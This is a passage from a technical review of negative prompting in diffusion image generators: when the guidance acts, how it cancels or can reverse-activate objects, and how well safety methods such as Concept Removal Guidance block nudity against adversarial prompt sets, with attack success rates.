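Only the first one fits, so the window must have removed the object in 54.16 percent of cases and full-length prompting in 63.46 percent. A small difference remains because the paper averages the six datasets' ratios instead of dividing the averages. The paper also describes cases in which the window fails and full-length prompting succeeds, which supports this reading. The human ratings have the same problem, since 65.11 / 80.35 is 81.0 percent, close to the printed 80.62.

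With the columns the right way round, the averages are as follows.

| Judge | Object removed, all 30 steps | Object removed, steps 5 to 15 | Window image closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.46% | 54.16% | 82.84% |
| People | 80.35% | 65.11% | 88.45% |

The window therefore lowers the removal rate by 9.3 percentage points according to GPT-4V and by 15.2 points according to people. GPT-4V's figure is between 7 and 11 points in each dataset. The human figure varies more, from under 4 points for COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, to over 23 for Places, a collection of scenes, so its average is less dependable.

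In return, the pictures change less. For the last column, judges said whether the image from the window schedule was more similar to the original than the image from the full-length schedule. The results are shares of comparisons, although the paper's text presents them as degrees of similarity. An even split would be 50 percent, so 82.84 and 88.45 percent are large leads for the window.

Some of this lead may come from failures. When the window leaves the object in place and full-length prompting removes it, the window's image looks more like the original. Ban and colleagues report that this happens in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Even if it happened in 20 percent of the comparisons and the window won them all, it would still have won about 79 percent of the rest (62.84 out of 80). Failures can therefore explain only a small part of the advantage, and the window does preserve more of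 the picture.

The reason the window removes fewer objects is less clear. The window provides 11 steps, and in the start-step test a negative prompt that began around step 5 needed only a few. One possible reason is that the timing varies. If a word reaches its target only at step 8, as "glasses" did, the window leaves it 8 steps, and some objects may need more or may already be too well formed. Another is that the window stops early. A negative prompt that begins after step 11 can't remove an object by itself, but one that is already working might use steps 16 to 30 to remove what remains. Full-length prompting differs from the window at both ends, and the experiment has no run from step 5 to step 30, which would have shown which end causes the loss.

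### When the object left behind is unsafe

Ban and colleagues were trying to edit pictures, where keeping the background unchanged is worth a few failures. If the window fails to remove a potted plant, the user can try another seed. In a safety system, every failure is an unsafe image that reaches someone, so it makes more sense to count failures than successes.

The window looks considerably worse by its share of missed objects than by its relative removal rate of 85 percent. Compared with full-length prompting, the window raises that share from 36.5 to 45.8 percent in GPT-4V's evaluation, an increase of a quarter, and from 19.7 to 34.9 percent in the human evaluation, an increase of more than three quarters. If unsafe content behaved like the objects in this test, then out of 1,000 images that would have contained it, the window would let through roughly 90 to 150 more than full-length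 prompting.

The closer match to the original is no benefit in these cases, because the original is the image the system is meant to prevent. It does matter for harmless requests, which an always-on safety prompt also affects. Most users of a public image generator would presumably benefit from a schedule that changes their pictures less. But every image that Ban and colleagues tested had something to remove, so their results don't show how much a safety prompt would change a harmless image. A developer would need to know that, as well as the miss rate, to choose between the two schedules.

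Full-length negative prompting isn't dependable either, as it missed between a fifth and over a third of the objects. Sammani and colleagues also found that negative prompts alone weren't reliable enough when they needed images without a certain concept, so they discarded any starting noise that still produced it.

Removal is even harder when the positive prompt asks for what the negative prompt names. In *PP-CFG*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 such cases. Their eight-step image generator had a removal rate of only 12.08 percent, though this was higher than that of the 50-step model used to train it. Prompts written to elicit unsafe images often create this conflict, so the 54 to 80 percent that Ban and colleagues measured may overstate how well negative prompts work for safety.

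The start-step test gives developers who still want to use a negative prompt for safety a reason to leave it out of the first few steps, but nothing in these experiments supports switching it off at step 15. Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong preset starts at about the same point as the window and continues to the end. It did better than a full-length negative prompt, but its other settings may explain that, so the result is only weak evidence for the schedule. Using the negative prompt only for the first few steps is also risky, because Ban and colleagues found that this can make the unwanted object appear in a picture that would otherwise not have contained it.

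## 2024: how a negative prompt cancels an object, and how an early one can create it

Ban and colleagues trace two opposite results of a negative prompt to the subtraction in the guidance formula. When the positive and negative predictions contain the same object in the same place, the subtraction removes it, which they call neutralization. When only the negative prediction contains the object, the subtraction pushes the image too far away from it. If the negative prompt then stops, the object can appear in an image that would not otherwise have contained it, which they call reverse activation. Neutralization has a fair amount of support from later work, but reverse activation has much less.

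### Cancelling a potted plant

Suppose the positive prompt leads to a room with a potted plant, and the negative prompt is "potted plant". Once the noisy image shows enough of the plant, the negative prediction contains a plant in the same spot as the positive prediction. The formula subtracts the negative prediction's plant from the positive prediction's, so the next step starts from an image with less of a plant.

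Some made-up numbers show when this works. Let one number stand for the amount of plant in a prediction, and let the guidance scale w be 6.5, so that

guided amount = 7.5 × positive amount − 6.5 × negative amount

| Situation | Positive amount | Negative amount | Guided amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The negative prompt has found the plant | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| It has found the plant, but no more strongly than the positive prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
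| It has not found the plant | 0.40 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Only the negative prediction contains a plant | 0 | 0.40 | −2.6 |

If the negative prediction doesn't contain the plant yet, the guided amount stays at 3.0, the same as with an empty prompt that adds no plant of its own. For an exact cancellation, the negative prediction must contain about 15 percent more of the plant than the positive one, because 7.5 / 6.5 is about 1.15. Equal amounts leave 0.40, so they remove only the amplification that guidance adds and don't fully cancel the plant. That may often be enough to keep the plant out of the image, since a model follows its prompt loosely without amplification.

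As evidence, Ban and colleagues compare attention maps from successful and failed removals. In a picture where the negative prompt removed a potted plant, the prompt's attention began to target the plant's location between steps 4 and 7 of 30 (t = 0.90 to 0.80). In a picture where it failed, attention didn't reach the plant in the lower right corner until step 8 (t = 0.77). By then the plant was nearly complete, and the negative prompt changed only fine details.

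These maps fit the hypothesis but don't test the arithmetic, because they don't measure how much of the plant each prediction contains. Step 8 also isn't late compared with the study's own start-step test, in which one negative prompt finished removing an object at about step 9. If arriving at step 8 was too late for this plant, the deadline must vary between images, and this plant may have formed faster than most.

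### What later work says about cancellation

A more direct test would change the contents of the negative prediction and keep everything else the same. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for safety reasons in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had undergone "unlearning", extra training to remove a concept such as nudity from a model. An unlearned model no longer responds to the word "nudity" as it used to, although a clever prompt can still make it draw naked people. If negative prompts work by cancellation, using "nudity" as the negative prompt should now leave little or nothing to subtract.

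On 95 prompts written to elicit nudity, one unlearned model produced safe images 71.6 percent of the time. Adding Safe Latent Diffusion, with a list of sexual terms as the unwanted content, did not change that figure. The researchers then replaced the words with a learned embedding, a vector they had tuned until it made the unlearned model reproduce unsafe images. With this vector as the negative prompt, 99 percent of the images were safe.

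The learned vector also changed the pictures more, so some of the gain may come from its stronger effect overall. But when Shin and colleagues compared several versions of the model, the vector gave more safety for the same amount of change. Their results for violence fit as well. The word list raised the share of safe images from 18.7 to 58.0 percent on the most lightly unlearned version, but lowered it from 60.7 to 56.0 percent on the most heavily unlearned one. The nudity results show no such trend, since the list added about 4 points on the lightest version and 5 on the heaviest.

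*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) includes failures that are harder to explain. In its examples from Stable Diffusion XL, the negative prompt "A pink elephant" failed to remove the elephant. The main prompt describes a banana and two pieces of cheese on a plate, then says that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere". Both prompts name the elephant, so the two predictions should cancel. Stable Diffusion 3 failed with a similar prompt about a cake. These are selected failures, so they don't give a failure rate, but they show that naming an object in both prompts isn't enough. The predictions also have to agree about where the object is, and the negative one has to contain enough of it.

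Cancellation also works poorly when the negative prompt names an essential part of the picture. *VSF* tests 200 such prompt pairs, such as a positive prompt for a bicycle and a negative prompt for its wheels, with two starting noises each. In 28-step runs with an ordinary negative prompt, a language model that can inspect images judged the part missing in only 30 percent of images. The part was judged missing in 19.5 percent of images from a faster version of the generator with no negative prompt, partly because some positive prompts already hinted at its absence.

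In models that finish an image in one to eight steps, the subtraction can fail completely. *VSF* describes a Canadian winter landscape made in four steps with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed, and the colours became badly oversaturated. The paper attributes this to the positive and negative predictions diverging in such models. Four steps also leave very little time for the negative prompt to affect the lake before the image is finished.

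These results support neutralization as an explanation of how negative prompts remove objects when they succeed, but they don't suggest that it happens reliably whenever both prompts mention the same thing.

### Glasses from a prompt against glasses

Reverse activation starts from the case in the last row of the table, where only the negative prediction contains the object. In one example from Ban and colleagues, the picture generated without a negative prompt has no glasses. When they apply "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first 3 of the 30 steps, the finished picture has glasses. When they leave the negative prompt on for longer, the glasses don't appear. A second example shows the same pattern.

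Writing "without glasses" in the positive prompt can also produce glasses, but this differs from reverse activation, where the positive prompt doesn't mention the object at all. Negative prompts were meant to get around this weakness of positive prompts. *VSF* traces it partly to text encoders, one of which gives "a dog running" and "a dog not running" a similarity of 0.92, higher than the 0.87 between "a dog" and "a dog running". *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) added "without" and the unwanted thing to prompts for FLUX. The score for keeping the thing out fell from 14.38 to 3.88, and some pictures gained an object that the original prompt hadn't produced.

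Ban and colleagues explain reverse activation with an analogy from physics. Every possible image is a point in a landscape, with natural-looking images in valleys and unnatural ones on high ground. A clear blue sky lies in one valley and a sky with the Eiffel Tower in another. Between them is a ridge of images with a blurry, half-formed tower, which is rare in photographs. A model that starts near the plain sky tends to return to it unless a prompt for a tower pushes it over the ridge.

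Suppose the negative prompt is "tower" and the positive prompt doesn't mention one. The negative prompt pushes the image away from the tower, up the far side of the sky valley. That position is unnatural too, so what the model has learned about how images look pulls the image back toward the tower. While the negative prompt stays on, the two forces balance and no tower appears. If it stops after a few steps, nothing opposes the pull, which, according to the researchers, then carries the image through the sky valley and over the ridge toward the tower.

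They add a more concrete reason, which is that subtracting a tower's features from a uniform background leaves a tower-shaped pattern, just as adding them does. In the table, −2.6 corresponds to a strong pattern in the shape of the object, even though its sign is wrong.

The landscape is a sketch that nobody computed for a real model. It also depends heavily on the image keeping its speed, because otherwise the pull would return the image to the bottom of the sky valley and leave it there. Ban and colleagues therefore have to demonstrate both the pull towards the object and the tendency to keep moving.

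### The inducing effect

They call the pull the inducing effect. To measure it, they compared two runs with the same positive prompt. One run used the negative prompt. The other used an empty prompt in its place, but the network still computed the negative prediction at each step without applying it. In both runs they asked how much of the positive prediction points in the same direction as the negative prediction, using the standard formula for a projection:

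projection = (⟨p, n⟩ / ‖n‖²) × n

Here p is the positive prediction, n is the negative prediction, ⟨p, n⟩ is the sum of their element-by-element products, and ‖n‖ is the length of n. The inducing effect at a given step is the projection in the run with the negative prompt minus the projection in the run without it. A positive difference means the negative prompt made the positive prediction more like the negative one.

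The researchers did this for 5 pairs of prompts with 10 starting noises each. The average difference was positive, which they take as confirmation that a negative prompt promotes its object within the positive prediction.

Both p and n estimate the noise in the same noisy image, so most of what they share is that noise, and n doesn't point in the direction of the object. Suppose the shared noise has length 10 and the negative prediction also contains an object component of length 1, at right angles to it. If the positive prediction contains no object, the number in brackets is 100/101, or 0.990. If it contains half as much of the object as the negative prediction, the number is 100.5/101, or 0.995. A slight change in how the two predictions estimate the noise could also produce this difference of half a percent.

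Subtracting the prediction for an empty prompt from the negative prediction would give a better direction, because it removes most of the shared noise. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) defines the direction of an unwanted concept this way. Repeating the projection along this direction would show whether the positive prediction really moves towards glasses or towers.

Even a clean result would not prove that an early negative prompt can create an object. A denoiser given an image with an odd, glasses-shaped mark should correct it, and that correction would count as a pull towards the object. But the correction might only repair the mark, without drawing a pair of glasses.

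There is more evidence for the overshoot than for its claimed effect. *ContrastiveCFG* (2024) notes that the negative term can grow as the image gets further from the unwanted concept, so it keeps pushing the image away even when no further push is needed. Choi and colleagues likewise report that a fixed negative scale distorts harmless details when the concept isn't in the image. Both papers describe damage to the image, but neither reports that the named object came back.

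### Momentum, or only a smooth path

Ban and colleagues call this tendency to keep going the momentum effect. They compared the noise prediction at each step with the previous one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two predictions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For prompts about objects such as the Eiffel Tower, glasses and ceiling fans, the similarity reached 0.995 in the first 25 steps.

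High similarity between neighbouring steps is normal in diffusion models, whatever they generate. *AB-Cache* (2025) calls it a common observation and notes that other researchers had already used it to save computation. *AccelAes* (2026) skips some runs of the network and estimates the missing noise predictions by extending a straight line through two earlier ones. In *Dream-Tac* (2026), a diffusion model that controls a robot has an average similarity of about 0.997 between neighbouring steps, even though its task doesn't involve removing glasses from an image.

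The whole path from noise to image is regular too. *On the Trajectory Regularity of ODE-based Diffusion Sampling* (2024) plots 30 randomly chosen paths from models trained on small pictures and finds that each stays very close to a straight line, with a similar shape regardless of content. *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2025) reports nearly the same "boomerang" shape across different models and conditions. So we would expect a figure of 99.5 percent from any smooth sampler, with or without a negative prompt.

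The similarity between consecutive predictions also reveals little about a single object. Suppose a prediction has a main part of length 1 and an object component of length 0.1 at right angles to it. If the object component vanishes at the next step, the similarity between the two predictions is still 1 / √1.01, or 99.5 percent. When an object makes up a tenth of the prediction or less, the measurement therefore can't distinguish whether it persists or disappears at once.

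A simpler explanation for why an early push lasts doesn't require momentum. In its basic form, a sampler computes each step from the current noisy image and the prompts, and it keeps only the image, not its earlier predictions. Three steps of pushing against "glasses" leave a mark on that image, and a network then given only "a woman" may treat a mark across her eyes as glasses and complete them. This is speculative, but it would be easy to test by switching off the negative prompt after three steps and inspecting the predicted clean image at step 4.

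The glasses may also appear by chance, since any change in the first steps can lead to a different picture, and some pictures of people include glasses even when the prompt doesn't mention them. In experiments by Sammani and colleagues, neutral prompts for a face sometimes produced glasses. One could test this explanation by applying an unrelated negative prompt such as "bicycle" for the first three steps and counting how often glasses appear. If they appear as often as with the negative prompt "glasses", the word itself isn't responsible.

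Measuring how often reverse activation happens would take far more images than the original study used. Sammani and colleagues chose their 100 starting noises per concept after checking how many they needed for stable success rates. If the true rate is 50 percent, an estimate from 10 noises has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100. The original study's two examples show that reverse activation can happen, but not how often, for which objects, or whether three steps is a typical length.

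*VSF*, a later paper, repeats the reverse activation finding in its summary of earlier research but doesn't test it. No independent replication appears to have been published, nor any study that looked for the effect and failed to find it.

### Using negative prompts to reach unusual images

Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, set out to use both effects. Image generators prompted for "a new type of pet" mostly draw cats and dogs, but the researchers wanted animals that nobody could name.

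Their method adds a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures. At every step, the generator predicts the clean image, and the program names what this preview shows, for instance "cat". That word goes into the negative prompt for the next step. If the picture then drifts towards a rabbit, "rabbit" goes in too. The previews are blurry, but within the first 3 to 5 of 28 steps the program's answers already agree about 90 percent with the finished picture.

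In a study with 25 participants, the images scored 4.55 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 1.75 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 when the prompt asked for something creative. They were still recognisable as members of their category, scoring 4.50 against 4.89 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-4o couldn't classify about 87 of 100 generated pets.

Golan and colleagues use the term "inducing effect" loosely when they credit it with pushing images into unexplored territory. As originally described, the effect leads towards whatever the negative prompt names, so a list containing "cat" and "dog" should bring back cats and dogs. The experiments fit neutralization better, because each word enters the list only after the object has begun to form and can be cancelled.

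One of their comparisons supports this reading. They took a list from one run and applied it from the first step of another run with different starting noise, where many of the words would name things that weren't forming. GPT-4o failed to identify the type of object in 6.5 percent of the images, no more than with an ordinary prompt and no list. With the adaptive method and the best vision-language model they tried, it failed in 40 percent. But a version that used only the latest answer did no better than the borrowed list, so accumulating words matters as well as choosing the right ones.

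Their evidence on momentum is more relevant to reverse activation. They found that updating the list in only the first 10 to 15 steps was enough to produce creative images. Their program then clears the negative prompt, but the unusual designs survived, which shows that an early negative prompt can have a lasting effect. The researchers attribute this to the momentum effect, although a layout that has already formed would also last without it.

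Golan and colleagues also ran negative prompts early and then stopped them, as in the case that produced the glasses, but they don't report that the named things came back. The two findings needn't conflict, because Golan and colleagues ran their negative prompts for at least a third of the steps instead of a tenth, and named things that the image already contained. They also judged the shorter windows from sample pictures of buildings, bags and jackets, where an occasional return would be easy to miss.

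### Could early safety guidance create unsafe images?

If reverse activation extends to unsafe content, the risk falls on users who ask for something harmless. Suppose a user requests a portrait, and a safety system applies "nudity" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps. The positive prediction contains no nudity to cancel, so the subtraction overshoots. By Ban and colleagues' reasoning, the portrait could then contain nudity that it would not have had without the safety system. A prompt that asks for nudity is less prone to this problem, because its positive prediction contains nudity to cancel.

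No one appears to have measured this for unsafe concepts. The attack success rate wouldn't show it, since it leaves out harmless prompts. A suitable test would use harmless prompts and generate each picture four times from the same starting noise: without safety guidance, with guidance in the first few steps only, with an unrelated negative prompt in those steps, and with guidance throughout. It would then compare how many unsafe images each version adds.

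The question matters in practice because some later safety methods act only in the earliest steps. Others, including *SP-Guard* (2025), come close to this pattern. *SP-Guard* uses the first steps to estimate how unsafe a prompt is, then sets a multiplier on its guidance to the maximum and lowers it to 1 in the later steps. The guidance weakens but doesn't stop. Its strength also depends on the prompt, so a harmless request should receive little guidance at any stage.

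In the images that led to the discovery of reverse activation, the object did not appear when the negative prompt stayed on. Until someone runs the test, this gives a developer who wants strong early guidance a reason to taper it instead of cutting it off after a few steps.

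## From late 2024: letting the emerging image decide when negative guidance acts

Ban and colleagues proposed the same window, steps 5 to 15 of 30, for every picture, although their own examples show negative prompts taking effect at different steps. In October 2024, Koulischer and colleagues proposed Dynamic Negative Guidance, which has no fixed window. At each step, it estimates the probability that the unwanted content is forming and strengthens the negative guidance as that probability rises. The idea draws on a theory that an image's features are decided in a series of short periods.

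### Short periods of decision

Gabriel Raya and Luca Ambrogioni, who later worked on Dynamic Negative Guidance, start *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) with a data set of two points, −1 and +1. Under heavy noise, each denoising step pulls the value towards the middle. Below a certain noise level, the middle becomes unstable, like the top of a hill between two valleys, and a small nudge decides which point the value ends at. Physicists call this kind of change spontaneous symmetry breaking.

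*Nonequilbrium physics of generative diffusion models* (2024) gives a formula for the moment of the split. For two groups of data centred at μ and −μ, each with variance σ², it is

t_S = ½ ln(μ² + √(σ⁴ − 2σ² + μ⁴ + 1))

This t_S is measured on a different scale from the noise time t, and the image weight at the split is e^(−t_S). When σ is 1, that weight is 1 / (μ√2). Groups with μ = 3 separate when the image weight reaches 0.24, and groups with μ = 1 only when it reaches 0.71. Under Stable Diffusion's schedule, these weights occur at about t = 0.75 and t = 0.35. Which group an image will belong to is therefore settled earlier in denoising when the groups differ more.

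In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) prove a more general result for data made up of several groups. They call the narrow interval in which a feature emerges a critical window, and they bound its position using the distance between groups and the spread within them. Under the theory, a diffusion model works as a hierarchical sampler, settling one feature after another. The proof requires each group to have a single peak, roughly like a bell curve, and the experiments on Stable Diffusion are preliminary, so the theory doesn't give the step at which glasses or nudity would emerge.

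*A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) describes a further phase, after an image's class is determined, in which the image can collapse onto a single training example.

If generation works this way, negative guidance against a concept should have the most effect during the steps that determine whether the concept appears in the image, and the best time to apply it should differ between concepts.

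### Ordinary guidance works best in a limited interval

Most research on the timing of guidance concerns the positive prompt. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that classifier-free guidance is harmful at high noise levels, useful at middle levels and largely unnecessary at low ones. Restricting it to the middle levels made generation faster and improved the record FID on ImageNet-512, a benchmark of labelled photographs, from 1.81 to 1.40.

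In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) used a published guidance interval for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL. It covers steps 13 to 32 of 40, or about t = 0.81 to t = 0.07 in noise time on Stable Diffusion's schedule. The interval starts at roughly the noise level where negative prompts first have something in the image to act on. This may be a coincidence, because early positive guidance does harm by drawing all the images for a prompt towards the same broad layout, whereas an early negative prompt has no target yet.

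Later work shows that no single interval suits every model. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Handke and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidance can start later in a model that already follows its condition well. The best interval also depends on the evaluation metric, and is later and narrower for FID than for a newer metric that agrees better with human judgement. In the paper's tests, guidance in the last steps was harmful as well as unnecessary.

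Chen and colleagues used an optimiser to set the guidance weight at each step. On one ImageNet model, the best FID was 5.79 with constant guidance, 5.33 with a limited interval and 5.29 with the optimised schedule. On another, the figures were 5.27, 4.81 and 4.83. Measured by FID, a well-placed interval therefore gave nearly all of the benefit.

They also show how an early mistake can last. For the prompt "a photo of four cups", strong constant guidance turned an ambiguous dark patch into the start of a fifth cup, which remained in the final image. With weaker early guidance, the patch stayed ambiguous and later steps removed it.

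### From a target to a guidance scale

All these schedules apply the same strength to every image at a given step. Koulischer and colleagues instead derived the strength of negative guidance from what it is supposed to produce.

Write p(x) for the probability that the model generates image x, and p(c−|x) for the probability that x contains the unwanted concept c−. The goal is to keep the model's usual images except for those with the concept, so the target is

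p(x) × (1 − p(c−|x))

An ordinary negative prompt with scale λ corresponds to a different target, p(x) / p(c−|x)^λ. Suppose the unwanted concept is an egg, and one picture has a 0.01 probability of containing one while another has a 0.0001 probability. Neither picture needs changing, but with λ = 1 the ordinary negative prompt favours the second over the first by a factor of 100, so it keeps pushing an image that almost certainly has no egg. The new target multiplies p(x) by 0.99 for the first picture and 0.9999 for the second, which makes almost no difference.

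To sample from the target, the model needs the gradient of its logarithm, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable fastest. With p as shorthand for p(c−|x), the logarithm splits into two terms:

log target = log p(x) + log(1 − p)

The chain rule gives the gradient of the second term:

∇ log(1 − p) = −∇p / (1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] × ∇ log p

By Bayes' rule, the remaining gradient is a difference that the network can already estimate:

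∇ log p(c−|x) = ∇ log p(x|c−) − ∇ log p(x)

A noise prediction is just such a gradient multiplied by a negative number that depends on the noise level. Substituting noise predictions for the gradients, and adding an adjustable strength λ₀, gives the method:

guided prediction = plain prediction − λ₀ × p/(1 − p) × (negative prediction − plain prediction)

The plain prediction is the one the model makes without the negative prompt. In the text-to-image tests, it is the positive prediction. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the unwanted concept is forming.

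| Probability p | Odds p/(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Early in denoising, heavy noise hides what the image will become, so p stays near its starting value. If the concept is rare, that value is low and the guidance is weak. Once the concept emerges, p rises, and the odds rise much faster.

In one test, λ₀ was 18 and p started at 0.01, so the guidance began at a strength of 0.18. The ordinary negative prompt used for comparison had a constant strength of 3.4, which Dynamic Negative Guidance exceeds once p passes 0.16.

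The weak start fits the delayed effect, but it isn't independent evidence for it, because the researchers choose the starting value. In their tests on handwritten digits, they set it to 0.25, which gives odds of 0.33 from the first step.

### Tracking the probability from step to step

A classifier trained on ordinary pictures can't supply p, because it works badly on very noisy ones. Koulischer and colleagues get an estimate from the two predictions that the formula already uses. Each prediction implies a forecast of the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler takes its step, which in this method includes some fresh randomness, and then compares the result with both forecasts:

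new log p = old log p − (distance to negative forecast² − distance to plain forecast²) / (2 × step variance)

If the new image is closer to the negative forecast, p rises, and if it is closer to the plain forecast, p falls. The updated p sets the guidance for the next step.

The value of p can fall sharply but rise only slowly, because a model trained only on cats forecasts a picture of a truck very poorly, while a general model forecasts a cat nearly as well as the cat model does. To compensate, the researchers shrink each change in p, typically to a fifth of its size, and add a small constant that pushes p upwards. They also keep p between a minimum and a maximum.

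Suppose p starts at 0.01 and every step adds 0.5 to its logarithm. After four steps p is 0.07 and the odds are 0.08. After eight steps they are 0.55 and 1.2, and after nine they are 0.90 and 9. A tenth step would take p to 1.48, which is impossible for a probability, so the maximum is necessary. In this example the guidance stays weak for most of the ten steps and then becomes strong over two steps.

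### Tests on digits, small photographs and text prompts

The most thorough tests used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The researchers tried to stop a general model from generating one class, such as airplanes, by guiding it away from a model trained only on that class. They repeated this for four classes in each data set, one at a time. They used a classifier to count the forbidden images that remained and to check whether the other classes still appeared equally often.

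When few forbidden images remained, Dynamic Negative Guidance kept better FID and class balance than ordinary negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion in every case. But on CIFAR-10, Safe Latent Diffusion could achieve a better FID at low safety, when airplanes still made up about 3 percent of the images, down from the original 10. Dynamic Negative Guidance also left some class imbalance. With zeros removed from MNIST, the model generated too many ones and sevens, which look least like a zero, and too few twos and fives.

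For Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers used ChatGPT to write five prompts that usually produce objects the prompts don't mention. For example, a prompt for a classic British breakfast tends to produce eggs, so its related negative prompt was "Egg, sausage". They also tried an unrelated negative prompt, "The view of a skyline". They generated 32 images per prompt and measured how similar each was to the image made without negative guidance.

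With unrelated negative prompts, p fell almost to zero and Dynamic Negative Guidance largely turned off, while ordinary negative prompting still changed the pictures. In one example of ordinary negative prompting, "Kids playing football" removed all the people from a medieval feast, probably because of the word "kids".

The researchers measured this selectivity by subtracting the average similarity with the related negative prompt from the average similarity with the unrelated one. A higher number means that a method changes pictures mainly when there is something to remove. Averaged over the five prompts, the difference is 0.052 for Dynamic Negative Guidance and 0.012 for ordinary negative prompting, although the paper prints the second figure as 0.007.

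The step at which the guidance was most active varied between prompts and between runs. Guidance that became active earlier changed the final image more. A fixed window would therefore be too early for some images and too late for others, as the theory of decision periods suggests.

But the researchers acknowledge that they never checked whether the unwanted object was gone. Similarity measures only how much a picture changed, so a breakfast with the same eggs on a different tablecloth would count as a change. They used only five prompts and tuned the settings separately for each. Users also lose some control, because raising λ₀ doesn't always strengthen the guidance.

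### The same feedback for positive prompts

Feedback Guidance, which Koulischer, Handke and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks the probability of the positive prompt in the same way. It assumes that the network has learned a blend, in which a share π of the images follow the prompt and the rest ignore it. Removing the second share gives

guidance scale = r / (r − (1 − π))

where r compares the current probability of the prompt with its starting value. A scale of 1 means no extra guidance. With π at 0.85, the value used for Stable Diffusion 2, the scale is 1.18 when r is 1. It rises to 4 if r drops to 0.2, and approaches 1 as r becomes large. Positive guidance thus grows when the requested content fails to appear, whereas negative guidance grows when the unwanted content does appear.

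In a test with 60 prompts at four levels of difficulty, harder prompts received more guidance on average. Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, which the model has probably memorised, needed little, and a chameleon on a graffiti-covered wall needed more. The amount could also differ greatly between two runs of the same prompt.

On ImageNet, though, feedback didn't improve on a carefully tuned interval. With a sampler that adds randomness at each step, FID was 5.00 for constant guidance, 3.59 for the interval and 3.76 for feedback alone. The text-to-image tests didn't compare the image quality of feedback with that of the other two methods.

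The researchers also note that the sampler follows the prompt's forecast and then uses the result to judge that forecast, which makes the forecast look better than it is. To correct for this, they subtract a constant at each step, derived from the user's settings for when guidance should become strong and when it should peak. The schedule therefore depends partly on the image and partly on these settings.

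Dynamic Negative Guidance has the reverse problem. Pushing the image away from the negative forecast makes that forecast look less accurate, so p falls. The update formula implies that the average fall is proportional to 1 + 2λ, where λ is the current guidance strength. Strong guidance can therefore switch itself off even if the unwanted object is still forming.

### Concept Removal Guidance and the trouble with odds

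In June 2026, Choi and colleagues criticised the use of odds for safety. Near p = 1, small errors in p have large effects. The odds are 49 at p = 0.98 and 99 at p = 0.99, so an error of one percentage point doubles the guidance.

They also argue that p is ambiguous for concepts described in words. In CIFAR-10, "not an airplane" means one of nine other classes, whereas "not nudity" covers nearly every possible picture and has no clear boundary for cases such as swimwear or a classical statue. Without a well-defined alternative, the estimate of p tends to stay at moderate values, and the guidance is too weak to remove anything.

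Their experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4 show both problems. They used a modified version of Dynamic Negative Guidance because the original way of combining the prompts brought little benefit in their tests. With each update of log p scaled by 0.5, the attack success rate on P4D, a set of prompts designed to elicit nudity, was 51.7 percent. Increasing λ₀ from 1 to 10 raised the rate to 64.2 percent, perhaps because the stronger guidance lowered the estimate of p. Scaling the updates by 1.5 cut the rate to 22.5 percent but often left harmless pictures oversaturated or blurred. Capping the guidance reduced this damage but let more unsafe images through.

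Their own method, Concept Removal Guidance, replaces the probability with a score that doesn't require an alternative class. At each step it computes

evidence = ‖positive − empty‖² − ‖positive − negative‖²

where the three names stand for noise predictions. The evidence is positive when the positive prediction is closer to the negative prediction than to the empty one. The full score adds k/2 times the evidence from the current step to a weighted average of the evidence from earlier steps. Choi and colleagues derive the current-step term from the predicted clean image, so it acts as a look ahead at the finished picture.

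If the score is below a threshold, the method leaves the positive prediction alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold:

guided prediction = positive − weight × (negative − empty)

weight = (score − threshold) / (k × ‖negative − empty‖²)

The researchers also multiply this weight by 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With their threshold of 30, raising the score from 50 to 51 raises the excess over the threshold from 20 to 21, so the push grows by only 5 percent for the same predictions. The push never rises sharply the way the odds do near p = 1.

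The look-ahead mattered, since lowering k from 16 to 2 and reducing the threshold in proportion raised the attack success rate on P4D from 2.6 to 12.6 percent.

### How well the remedy works

The main test used 50-step runs and several sets of prompts designed to elicit nudity. The table gives attack success rates for three of these sets. FID here measures unwanted change by comparing each method's images for harmless prompts with those of the unprotected model.

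| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | FID, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 62.59 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.74 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, modified | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.05 |

Concept Removal Guidance had by far the lowest rates on P4D and UnlearnAtk and changed harmless pictures least. On MMA-Diff, Dynamic Negative Guidance did slightly better. The improvement over ordinary negative prompting also appeared in newer models. On P4D, the rate fell from 20.5 to 6.0 percent for Stable Diffusion XL, and from 13.9 to 6.0 percent for Stable Diffusion 3. Violence was harder to remove. Between 25 and 30 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 63 to 76 percent for an ordinary negative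 prompt.

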